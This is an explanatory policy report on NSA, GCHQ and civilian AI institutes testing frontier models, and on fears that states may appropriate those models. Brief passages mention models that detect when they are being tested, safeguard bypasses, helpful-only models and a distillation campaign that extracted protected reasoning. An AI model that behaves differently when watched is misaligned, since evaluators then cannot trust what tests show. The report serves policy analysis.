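# National Security Agencies as Frontier AI Model Evaluators and the Fear of State Appropriation

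## Government model testing, forms of access and forms of appropriation

Governments test the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities, often before the developer releases them. In the United States and the United Kingdom, intelligence and defence agencies join civilian testing bodies in this work. The same agencies want to use the models, and their governments have legal powers over what private companies make. This combination raises fears of appropriation, which here means that a state uses, copies, controls or takes a private model beyond what its developer freely agreed to.

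A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini are the best-known American families. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which for practical purposes are the model. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model without the developer's staff, training data or permission. Most leading American developers keep the weights secret and sell access instead. Customers send text to a model running on machines the company controls and receive an answer. Other developers release some open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

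### Why governments test, and why intelligence agencies take part

Much of the recent urgency comes from computer security. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider make software do something its owner does not want. According to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, an AI model first found a previously unknown vulnerability in 2024, and reported finds still came in ones and tens through most of 2025. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, found more than 500. Anthropic then reported that its Mythos model had found thousands of serious ones, including flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Such a list can help a software company make repairs or an attacker break in, so it matters a good deal who gets the model first. Pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body evaluates a model before release, gives a government time to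 learn what the model can do while few people have it.

Civilian bodies already do a lot of government model testing. In the United States, the main one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

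Some questions are hard for a civilian tester to answer, though. If a model can break into a well-defended network, whether that adds to the danger depends on what hostile states can already do, and most of the evidence on that is classified. Designing a realistic test also requires people who have attacked defended networks themselves, and governments employ most such people in secret agencies. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, an Axios article, VandeHei (2026) called the National Security Agency (NSA) the only federal agency with the skills and staff to "red-team" the top models, meaning to attack them deliberately to find weaknesses. CAISI's record makes that claim too broad for testing in general, but it is more convincing for code-breaking, the article's main subject. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI of unexpectedly fast progress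 on mathematics that could help defeat encryption. Judging how serious that is requires knowing which codes protect what and how close anyone else has come to breaking them. The NSA has had that knowledge for decades and cannot publish it for others to use.

### The two missions of a signals-intelligence agency

The NSA, which is part of the US Defense Department, and its British counterpart, GCHQ, are signals-intelligence agencies, which intercept and decode communications. The NSA describes its work as covering both foreign signals intelligence and cybersecurity, meaning the protection of military and other sensitive government systems. GCHQ also does defensive work, largely through its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

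The two jobs draw on the same skills but sometimes conflict. When an agency discovers a vulnerability in a widely used product, its defenders want the manufacturer to fix it, but its collectors may want it left alone because a foreign ministry or a terrorist uses the same product. GCHQ and the NCSC (2018) acknowledged this conflict when they published their "Equities Process", the procedure for deciding whether to disclose a vulnerability or "retain" it. Disclosure is the default, and according to IPCO's *The Equities Process*, keeping a flaw secret requires a clear and overriding national security benefit. IPCO, the office of the commissioner who oversees British surveillance powers, also oversees this process and has had a statutory basis for doing so since December 2022.

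Keeping vulnerabilities secret carries risks. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, pointed to EternalBlue, an NSA exploit (a working tool that takes advantage of a vulnerability) that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers made public. Everyone running the affected software was then exposed to a tool their own or an allied government had built. But separating the defenders from the intelligence agencies would not obviously help. An NCSC official quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret* argued that if the centre stood outside GCHQ, the intelligence community would still hunt for vulnerabilities, but the defenders would see fewer of them and have less say in what happened next.

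AI testing raises the same dilemma. A test of a model's hacking ability can uncover flaws in real software as a by-product. It can also uncover weaknesses in the model, such as a prompt that bypasses its safeguards. An agency with only a defensive mission would report both, but an agency that also has an offensive mission must decide whether to report them or keep them for its own use.

### Levels of access

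The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in 2026, "We want access to all the models." Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* noted that "access" could mean using a company-run service, deploying a version inside a government environment, or receiving a model for security testing. The form of access largely determines what an agency could do with a model beyond testing it.

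At the lowest level of access, the tester sends queries to a service that the company runs. The tester could also use the model for ordinary work, such as translating documents or writing code, and save the answers. The company can usually see how much the account is used, limit its use and close it. This kind of access is easy to lose. Parts of the NSA, for example, were temporarily without Anthropic's Mythos 5 during the company's dispute with the administration over export controls.

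Reducing a model's safeguards makes it more useful to testers and to anyone else with access. Public models refuse many dangerous requests, which hides what they could have done. Developers therefore "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST. One such version is the "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the extreme case of a malicious evaluator using a helpful-only model to help carry out a cyberattack. This case is extreme for an ordinary testing company, but an agency whose lawful duties include breaking into foreign networks could use the model this way without malice, because the testers' colleagues may want it for their own work.

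At the next level, a copy of the model runs inside a government environment. An agency that tests with secret material would want this to avoid sending the material to a company's servers, and CAISI's agreements with developers allow for testing in classified environments. Government agencies already use such copies for purposes other than testing. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that its Venado supercomputer, which had moved to a classified network, was running OpenAI's o3 model for national security research. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that his company, Anthropic, was the first frontier developer to put models on the US government's classified networks.

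At this level, the developer may no longer see how its model is used. Anthropic told a federal appeals court in April 2026 that once the Pentagon has deployed its technology, the company has no visibility into it and no "kill switch", as reported in Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). The company had a motive to stress this because it was contesting a Defense Department finding that it posed a supply-chain risk, and Newsday described the filing as an attempt to debunk that label. Still, a statement to a court carries some weight, and the arrangement it describes is what one would expect on a network sealed off from the outside. A government user there could use a test copy for operational work, and the developer would have only the contract to rely on.

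The last level is possession of the weights themselves. The holder can run the model on any suitable machine, retrain it, remove its remaining safeguards and make further copies. The developer has no technical way to recall it. This level is not sharply separated from the one below, because a model running on government hardware must have its weights on that hardware in some form. Whether staff can read and copy the files depends on encryption, who administers the machines and what can be taken out of the building.

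How much of a model's internals a tester can see is a separate question from where the model runs. Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access. Black-box access means sending queries and reading outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word, and the ability to train the model further on the tester's own data. White-box access gives a full view of the model's internal activity. A developer can offer even white-box access through a controlled interface, so that the weights never leave its servers. This lowers the risk of leaks but does not remove it. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which outsiders worked out a model's size and architecture from its word probabilities, and they warn that white-box access might let a tester reconstruct some of the weights.

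Models increasingly detect when they are being tested, which casts doubt on their behavior in tests. Apollo Research (2026), a company that evaluates models, argues that outside evaluators need white-box access to counter this. According to *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, developers will not grant such access because it could expose trade secrets. The paper proposes special hardware that would let testers take measurements without seeing the raw parameters. A developer who withholds access for fear of appropriation therefore also gets a weaker test.

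The extent of the NSA's own access is not public. Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, gave the agency a leading role in testing models' cyber abilities under a voluntary framework. The White House finalised that framework in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

### Four forms of appropriation

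Use beyond testing is the mildest form of appropriation and the easiest to slide into. An agency receives a model to evaluate, then uses it for intelligence work or another purpose the developer did not agree to. An agency that buys a licence and keeps to its terms is a customer, even if it uses the model for intelligence work, because the developer has agreed to that use.

Copying means the state keeps the model, or enough of it to reproduce what it does, without the developer's consent. Keeping a test copy after the evaluation ends would count, as would training a government model on the tested model's answers.

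Control over release leaves the model with its developer but lets the state decide who can access it and when. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, reports that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. VandeHei's article reported in December 2026 that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". This claim remains undocumented. The article names neither the models nor a source, and the claim is hard to reconcile with Executive Order 14409, which rules out mandatory licensing of new models.

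Compelled supply or seizure is the most drastic form, in which the state orders a developer to provide a model on the state's terms, or takes it. Because this form rests on legal power, a government could in principle use it against a company that had never given testers access.

| Form of appropriation | Access that makes it easier |
|---|---|
| Use beyond testing | Any level. Reduced safeguards widen the range of tasks, and a copy in a government environment can hide the use from the developer. |
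| Copying | Queries allow imitation only. A copy in a government environment may put the weights within reach, and whoever holds the weights can duplicate them at will. |
| Control over release | None needed. Early test results can supply the reason for a restriction. |
| Compelled supply or seizure | None needed. A copy already on government machines leaves less to demand. |

Refusing to cooperate with testers therefore protects a developer against the first two forms but does little to prevent the others. It might even make the others more likely, if officials take the refusal as a reason to use compulsion.

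### Copying weights and distilling answers

The weights need close guarding because they can be copied quickly. Assuming one byte per parameter, a model with one trillion parameters takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A network link of 10 gigabits per second can transfer those 8 × 10¹² bits in 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes.

This assumes that the copier can read the files, that the link runs at full speed and that nobody cuts it off. The model's size is realistic, since Aspen Digital gives 2.4 trillion parameters for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, which would take 32 minutes to copy on the same assumptions. Storing each parameter in two bytes doubles the time, and a link a tenth as fast increases the 13 minutes to more than two hours. Executive Order 14409 allows the government up to 30 days with a model before its developer releases it to other trusted partners,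 which is over 3,000 times as long as the basic transfer needs. Keeping the weights off the tester's machines prevents copying, as do controls on what can leave those machines, but a time limit on testing does not.

Distillation is a slower form of appropriation and yields less. It means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distillation becomes a form of copying when an outsider does it without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of conducting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a campaign that targeted the model's protected reasoning, the internal record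 of how it works through a task. The operators extracted this reasoning by manipulating their exchanges with the model, without breaking encryption or getting into a database.

Someone who steals a model's weights immediately has the complete model, whereas distillation produces a different model with some of the original's abilities, and only after the distiller has paid to train it. Distillation also leaves the developer with traces it can act on. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that, by October 2026, new defences had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99 percent.

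Those defences might be less effective against a government tester. Matching the 16 million exchanges within a 30-day window would take about six queries a second, a rate that ordinary automated testing could plausibly reach. The tester's account would also be genuine, so there would be no fraud to detect. An agency that can only query a model could in principle use an evaluation as cover for distilling it, but it would still need a capable model of its own to train and the staff to do it. An agency that already runs a copy of the model on its own machines would have little reason to distil it.

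## The UK and US AI institutes and their links to intelligence agencies

An intelligence agency can take part in testing without its own agreement with a developer by joining through a civilian institute that already has one. The United Kingdom and the United States each founded such an institute in November 2023, and each called it the AI Safety Institute. Both governments dropped the word "safety" in 2025, when Britain's institute became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February and America's became CAISI in June. Some critics took Britain's new name as a sign of a shift towards defence and intelligence. The NSA had joined the American institute's work about six months before that institute's name changed.

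### How the British remit changed

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025. The UK government's press release that day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would concentrate on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The release also narrowed the remit, saying the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

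Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in the OECD's policy database, describes the new mandate as broader than the old one because it covers both safety and security. That description is generous, since the new mandate leaves out bias. Ministers did remain concerned about more than criminals and hostile states. In a statement to Parliament ten days after the Munich speech, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), they warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them.

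In July 2026 the prime minister broke up the science ministry and transferred the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, the Cabinet Office also leads on AI adoption across the civil service. One department is therefore responsible both for testing frontier models and for getting officials to use them. People worry about a similar overlap at the NSA, but civil servants drafting letters have much less use for a model without safeguards than a spy agency does.

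### GCHQ, Dstl and the Home Office

The February 2025 press release gives more detail about the institute's partners than about their joint work. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's science organisation, would help assess the risks of frontier AI. The Home Office and the institute would research crime together, including how to stop people using AI to make child sexual abuse images. The institute would also work with the Laboratory for AI Security Research, a government-backed research programme, and with "the national security community", and would build on the expertise of the NCSC. The release does not name GCHQ, of which the NCSC is part.

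The terms of these partnerships do not appear to be public. The press release cites no statute, contract or memorandum for any of them. It also does not specify whether Dstl or NCSC staff sit in on tests, can query unreleased models themselves, or may keep the results for other work. Outsiders can therefore tell that the institute has ties to GCHQ's defensive arm, but not whether a developer's model or test results are ever shared through those ties.

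The institute is part of a government department and has no direct regulatory powers, so developers give it access voluntarily. Any limits on what its partners do with the material it receives must come from general law or unpublished agreements.

The best-documented link is Adam Beaumont, GCHQ's former chief AI officer, who became the institute's interim director in September 2025, as the news site Transformer first reported. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also describes the institute as a partner of the NCSC and says that Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, advises the prime minister on AI. A director from GCHQ brings contacts and an understanding of what the agency would find useful. His career does not show that GCHQ receives models from the institute, and an institute that tests models' hacking ability has good reasons to hire someone with his background.

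### The American institute and the TRAINS taskforce

The US Commerce Department created its AI institute at President Biden's direction (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). In August 2024, the institute announced research and testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

Three months later, the US AI Safety Institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chairs. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the founding members included the NSA and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which promotes military use of AI. The others were the Department of Energy with ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. Members would develop test methods together, assess national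 security risks and carry out joint red-teaming. Their work would cover subjects ranging from nuclear, chemical and biological security to "conventional military capabilities". By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies.

The NSA gained its formal role in US model testing under the Biden administration, before the US institute dropped "safety" from its name. This weakens the idea that the renaming gave intelligence agencies a role in testing.

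Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that renaming on June 3, 2025, complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) says CAISI will make voluntary agreements with developers and lead "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also assess foreign models, look for hidden malicious behaviour in them, and represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. It would coordinate with the Defense Department, the intelligence community and other bodies on both methods and tests.

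Unlike the British announcement, the American one does not list any subject that the institute would drop, so observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), writing at Harvard, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, an article from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described the change as the same core mission under a new name. MacKenzie's account has proved more accurate about testing, since the evaluations continued and more developers took part.

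The word "unclassified" in CAISI's remit turned out to matter more than its new name. The remit gave CAISI the lead on unclassified testing but did not settle who would lead classified tests.

The centre changed its name again in autumn 2026, after President Trump announced that the United States would call AI "super intelligence" (CNA, *Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight*, 2026). NIST's page for the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, gives the new name and a remit that is almost word for word the old one, with "SI" in place of "AI" and the same limit to unclassified evaluations.

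### The agreements of May 2026

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of developers with announced agreements to five. The new agreements cover joint research and the evaluation of models before and after release. CAISI had already renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. By that date it had conducted more than 40 evaluations, often using model versions with reduced safeguards.

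The agreements allow classified testing and let evaluators "from across government" take part, with feedback going through the TRAINS taskforce. The NSA belongs to the taskforce, so its staff could in principle work with an unreleased Google model that lacks its usual safeguards, even though Google signed with the Commerce Department. This is the most direct way that access given to a civilian tester could reach a spy agency.

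It is not known whether anyone has used it this way. NIST did not name the agencies that took part in any particular evaluation. Its announcement mentions no limits on what visiting evaluators may keep or reuse, though the agreements may contain them. Transformer reported that in May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website that gave details of the agreements with the three companies.

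### Commerce against the spy agencies

By this time, the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies disagreed over who should evaluate models, according to a Washington Post report cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role*. Nextgov/FCW's own anonymous sources expected the NSA to handle classified testing under a forthcoming executive order. The outlet concluded that the administration preferred the intelligence agencies to lead.

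Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access to models that could be used for hacking and cyberdefence. He also wanted the Commerce Department to have a role. His argument for early access is strong, because an agency that defends military networks needs to know what attackers will soon be able to do, but it does not follow that the agency should run the testing.

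Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, moved policy much closer to the intelligence agencies' position. It assigned classified testing of models' cyber abilities to the treasury secretary and the heads of the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and told them to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". It let the NSA director decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. The Wall Street Journal, as summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, described the order as a win for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Some officials objected that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

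The objection is only partly fair. CAISI's remit covers unclassified evaluations, so a classified test did not simply duplicate its work. But CAISI had just signed agreements that allowed for classified testing. It also had the developers' cooperation and a staff that Transformer ranks among the strongest technical teams in Washington. Building on CAISI's position would have been a reasonable alternative to starting a second process.

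CAISI's good relations with developers did not give it much power inside the government. It seems to have tested an Anthropic model only days before the administration forced the company to take the model offline, but Transformer found that the evaluation had little apparent influence on the decision. Transformer attributed the outcome to a struggle among senior officials, business leaders and others the president listens to. The division of work was still unclear in August, when the NSA's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part in the new voluntary programme, as Defense One reported.

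### The halt to publication

On June 9, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the order. The Journal's unnamed sources said Cairncross was one of those officials and linked the instruction to growing concern that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI would continue to evaluate models and share its work inside government. A White House spokeswoman replied only that many agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda.

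There is a real security argument for keeping some findings secret, since a detailed account of what a model can break could help an attacker. But the reported instruction covered public reports in general, and even Ted Budd, a Republican senator who supports the NSA's role, thought this went too far. In a letter of June 26 to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, Budd praised the NSA's "world-class cybersecurity expertise" and said he wanted it and CAISI to work together (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He asked the administration to let CAISI continue its mission and publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and let American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

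CAISI still published some work during the halt. On July 17 it released an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model as capable overall as GPT-5.2, an American model released about six months earlier. In November the centre asked for public comments on draft guidance for measuring how much a model helps its user, as described in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). An Associated Press story of November 8, carried in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), therefore overstated the halt when it reported that the centre had "stopped publishing its research".

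General guidance and at least one assessment of a Chinese model have continued. This would fit a halt aimed at findings on American models, though no published order confirms that. If the government delays a release because of a secret test, outsiders cannot judge whether the danger was real or officials had another motive.

### Whether developers trust a security body less

Developers have so far shown little sign of becoming more guarded when a testing body takes on a security remit, even though they would be handing their most valuable product to people closer to the military and the spy agencies.

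In the United States, both original partners stayed when the institute's remit changed, and three more companies signed agreements. NIST (2025) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had made concrete security improvements after joint testing by CAISI and the British institute. Developers also continued to supply models with reduced safeguards "frequently", which suggests they did not thoroughly distrust CAISI. OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI around the time of the executive order.

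Developers have also kept working with Britain's institute, which has the closer personal link to signals intelligence. In the press release announcing the institute's new name, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to "continue to work closely" with it. The same release announced a separate partnership between Anthropic and the government, so a friendly statement was to be expected. Developers' technical documents are better evidence of cooperation. Transformer found that OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI.

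These agreements don't prove that developers trust the institutes, because signing may be the safest choice for a company that wants government contracts or fears tougher rules. Soni's *Microsoft, xAI and Google will share AI models with US government* reports that the three new American agreements came a week after the Pentagon announced deals with seven AI companies to use their technology on classified networks. The agreements also came after Mythos had alarmed officials about AI-assisted hacking, when refusing to sign would have looked bad.

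Timing also limits the evidence, because all five American companies signed before Executive Order 14409 gave the NSA its leading role. Their signatures show that they would accept a civilian tester with a security remit and intelligence partners, but not that they would be equally willing to deal with the NSA directly. OpenAI's support for a stronger CAISI could even mean that it would rather keep a civilian body between itself and the NSA, although it might equally simply want a better-funded tester.

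### Independence and neglected harms

The evidence that CAISI has lost independence is stronger, but most of it concerns the White House. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost his job as director after four days. Transformer reported that the White House had intervened, partly out of hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. Two anonymous former officials told the Associated Press that by November a White House office had asked the centre's officials to report to it informally.

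Critics in the Associated Press story feared that the administration might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others argued that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The Associated Press put the centre's annual allocation at $10 million, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer added a share of a government loan to reach $15 million, and estimated that UK AISI had almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. The US centre's small budget makes it more dependent on other agencies for specialists, secure computers and classified knowledge, and the NSA is among the agencies best able to provide them.

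The complaint about neglected harms is easiest to support in Britain, where the government openly dropped bias from its AI institute's remit. An AI system that treats job applicants or benefit claimants unfairly can do serious damage without endangering national security. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, also objected to the partnership with Dstl, which it saw as a sign that the government was moving towards using frontier AI in defence. It warned that the models' own cyber vulnerabilities made such use a security risk. The official documents describe the partnership only as a way to assess risks, so they do not establish that the government was moving in that direction.

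In the United States, recent work fits the narrower list of "demonstrable risks". The centre's first benchmark with the company Scale AI, published in October 2026, consists of 600 questions about chemistry with both beneficial and harmful uses. Scale's policy head told FedScoop that the government had chosen the subject (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Scale found that models usually answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dangerous. A body concerned only with safety might well have commissioned the same test. Security and safety priorities overlap much less on harms such as discrimination, which neither institute's current remit mentions.

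## The NSA's classified test for frontier models

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), has a narrower scope than either institute. It ordered a classified test of how much an AI model could help someone break into computers, and gave the NSA's director the main say over the result. Section 3, on frontier models, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to build the test and to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government early access.

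### Section 3 of the order

The three bodies first had to create a "classified benchmarking process". A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that lets testers compare models. For hacking, the tasks might include finding a flaw in a program or getting into a simulated company network, but the real ones are secret. They also had to choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order doesn't give a number or a description for that threshold. Developers and researchers would see the assessments only "as appropriate".

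The order's next sentence matters most for the NSA's power, but it is ambiguous. It gives "such a determination" to the NSA director, who must consult the national cyber director, the president's science and technology assistant, the head of CISA and others. Taken literally, "such a determination" seems to mean choosing the threshold, because that is what officials must determine under the preceding sentence. Rosen and O'Brien, in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, instead read it as deciding which models count as covered. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) concludes that the director has both powers. That is probably right in practice, since the order names nobody else to apply the threshold to a particular model.

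Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development would count as covered. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". It can also work with the government to choose those partners, to help make critical infrastructure harder to attack.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, who may get the model well before the public does. Several news reports wrongly described the 30 days as a period before public release. A developer that used the whole window and then gave its partners a month of early access would keep the model from ordinary customers for about two months.

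Helping to select trusted partners gives officials some influence over who gets a model. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, Anthropic had already voluntarily delayed the release of Mythos and shared a preview with 150 key players in cyber defence so that they could repair flaws first. The order gives the government a part in such choices but sets no criteria for them. A security company without early access could lose business to a competitor that has it.

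The order also calls for "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The requirement on use matters most for appropriation. It could confine the NSA to testing through a purpose limitation, a rule that information obtained for one purpose may not be used for another, or it could be loose enough to permit operational work too. Theo Bearman, an IAPS researcher whom Rosen and O'Brien quote, evidently expected some operational work, since he wanted agencies to have enough time for testing "alongside the government leveraging the model's capabilities for defensive purposes". The order leaves the limits on use to the framework and has no clause on what the government must return or delete when the 30 days are over.

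Section 3 ends with a clause saying that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. The clause stops officials from relying on section 3 to create a licensing system, but section 5 preserves whatever powers other laws already give them. It is therefore weaker than an explicit prohibition, which is how Defense One described it. In the same month, the administration used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market.

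An earlier draft had a 90-day window. Trump rejected that draft in May, hours before a planned signing ceremony, and told reporters he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser who reportedly led the opposition to the draft, called the cut to 30 days a "game changer" because developers could now comply without delaying releases. They can avoid delays only if the government can test a model while they are still preparing it for release. Bearman preferred a longer window, noting that outside evaluators had already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time developers allowed them.

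### What a developer can decline

A developer can refuse to give the government access under the framework, but it cannot refuse to have its model labelled. Christopher Koopman, chief executive of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, raised this objection on the day Trump signed the order, Breaking Defense reported. He added that developers can neither see nor contest the benchmark behind the label.

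The order supports him on both points. It provides no appeal, and under section 5 it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. Executive orders routinely include such a clause, which does not cancel rights under other laws. But a developer that wanted to challenge a label, or complain that an agency had misused its model, would have to find another law to sue under.

However, the NSA needs access to a model to test it. Once a model is on sale, the agency can buy access and run the benchmark without the developer's help. Before release, it would need the developer's cooperation or another route, such as joining an evaluation under one of CAISI's agreements. A developer that gave no government body early access could probably avoid a label based on test results until its model was public. Koopman's objection is therefore strongest after release, when the 30-day window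 no longer matters.

The label also has few direct consequences. The order attaches no fine, delay or other duty to it. The label determines which models participating developers are asked to provide. It can also help a model spread, because section 2 directs CISA to help government agencies, hospitals, banks and utilities get access to covered models where appropriate.

A label could do more damage in combination with other powers. An official finding that a model is unusually good at hacking would be useful evidence for restricting its export, and the June controls showed that this administration was willing to restrict exports. Developers have to consider that when deciding whether to join a voluntary scheme. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress examine how the action against Anthropic might affect companies' compliance with the order. It also warned that participating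 companies may face more probing questions about their models' architecture, training data and red-teaming results.

### The unpublished framework

On August 3, 2026, the White House announced that it had completed the framework by its August 1 deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Officials would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The next day, officials went through it with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, called the document discussed at that meeting a draft and could not establish whether it was final. CBS News later reported that the White House had finalised it in August.

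The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that the administration did not have to "broadcast" something just because it was unclassified. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

McGuire has the better argument. If the NSA published its test tasks, developers could train models on them and attackers could learn what the agency considers difficult. Publishing the rules on who may use a model, for what purpose and for how long would reveal much less. The government could publish those rules without the details of how it stores models. The public could then see whether the order's requirement on "use" limits the NSA to testing.

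The White House disclosed one limit on August 4, when it told major developers that the programme would not include open-weight models. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports that on the same day National Cyber Director Cairncross told a security conference he wanted American open-source AI to become the world's preferred choice. He also argued that traditional regulation would strangle the industry and be obsolete within 48 hours.

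Leaving open-weight models out of the test may help American developers compete, but it is hard to justify on security grounds. Testing before release matters more for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because nobody can recall published weights. The NSA can still download the model after release and test it without permission. It would probably have to examine Chinese open-weight models the same way, since their developers have little reason to join a voluntary American programme.

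The NSA wants broader access than the framework provides. In August its deputy director, Kosiba, asked for access to all models, without limiting the request to closed models or those above the threshold. Defense One reported that the agency was holding extensive discussions with leading developers, but Kosiba did not say whether any had provided an unreleased model or confirm that the early-access programme was fully operating. He may partly have meant access for the agency's own work, since a presidential memorandum in June had told national security agencies to give their staff the most advanced models without delay.

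The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the order relies on existing appropriations and leaves unclear what resources the technical work needs and which organisations should do it.

### The September accord and the intelligence director's task force

While the framework remained private, Trump signed a public agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on September 29 with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page document that calls for four layers of control at each company developing frontier models. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and a board committee oversees everyone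 involved.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though it leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law later. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. In Mascellino's account, none of the four layers involves giving a model to the NSA, so a developer could keep every promise in the accord and still decline the government's test.

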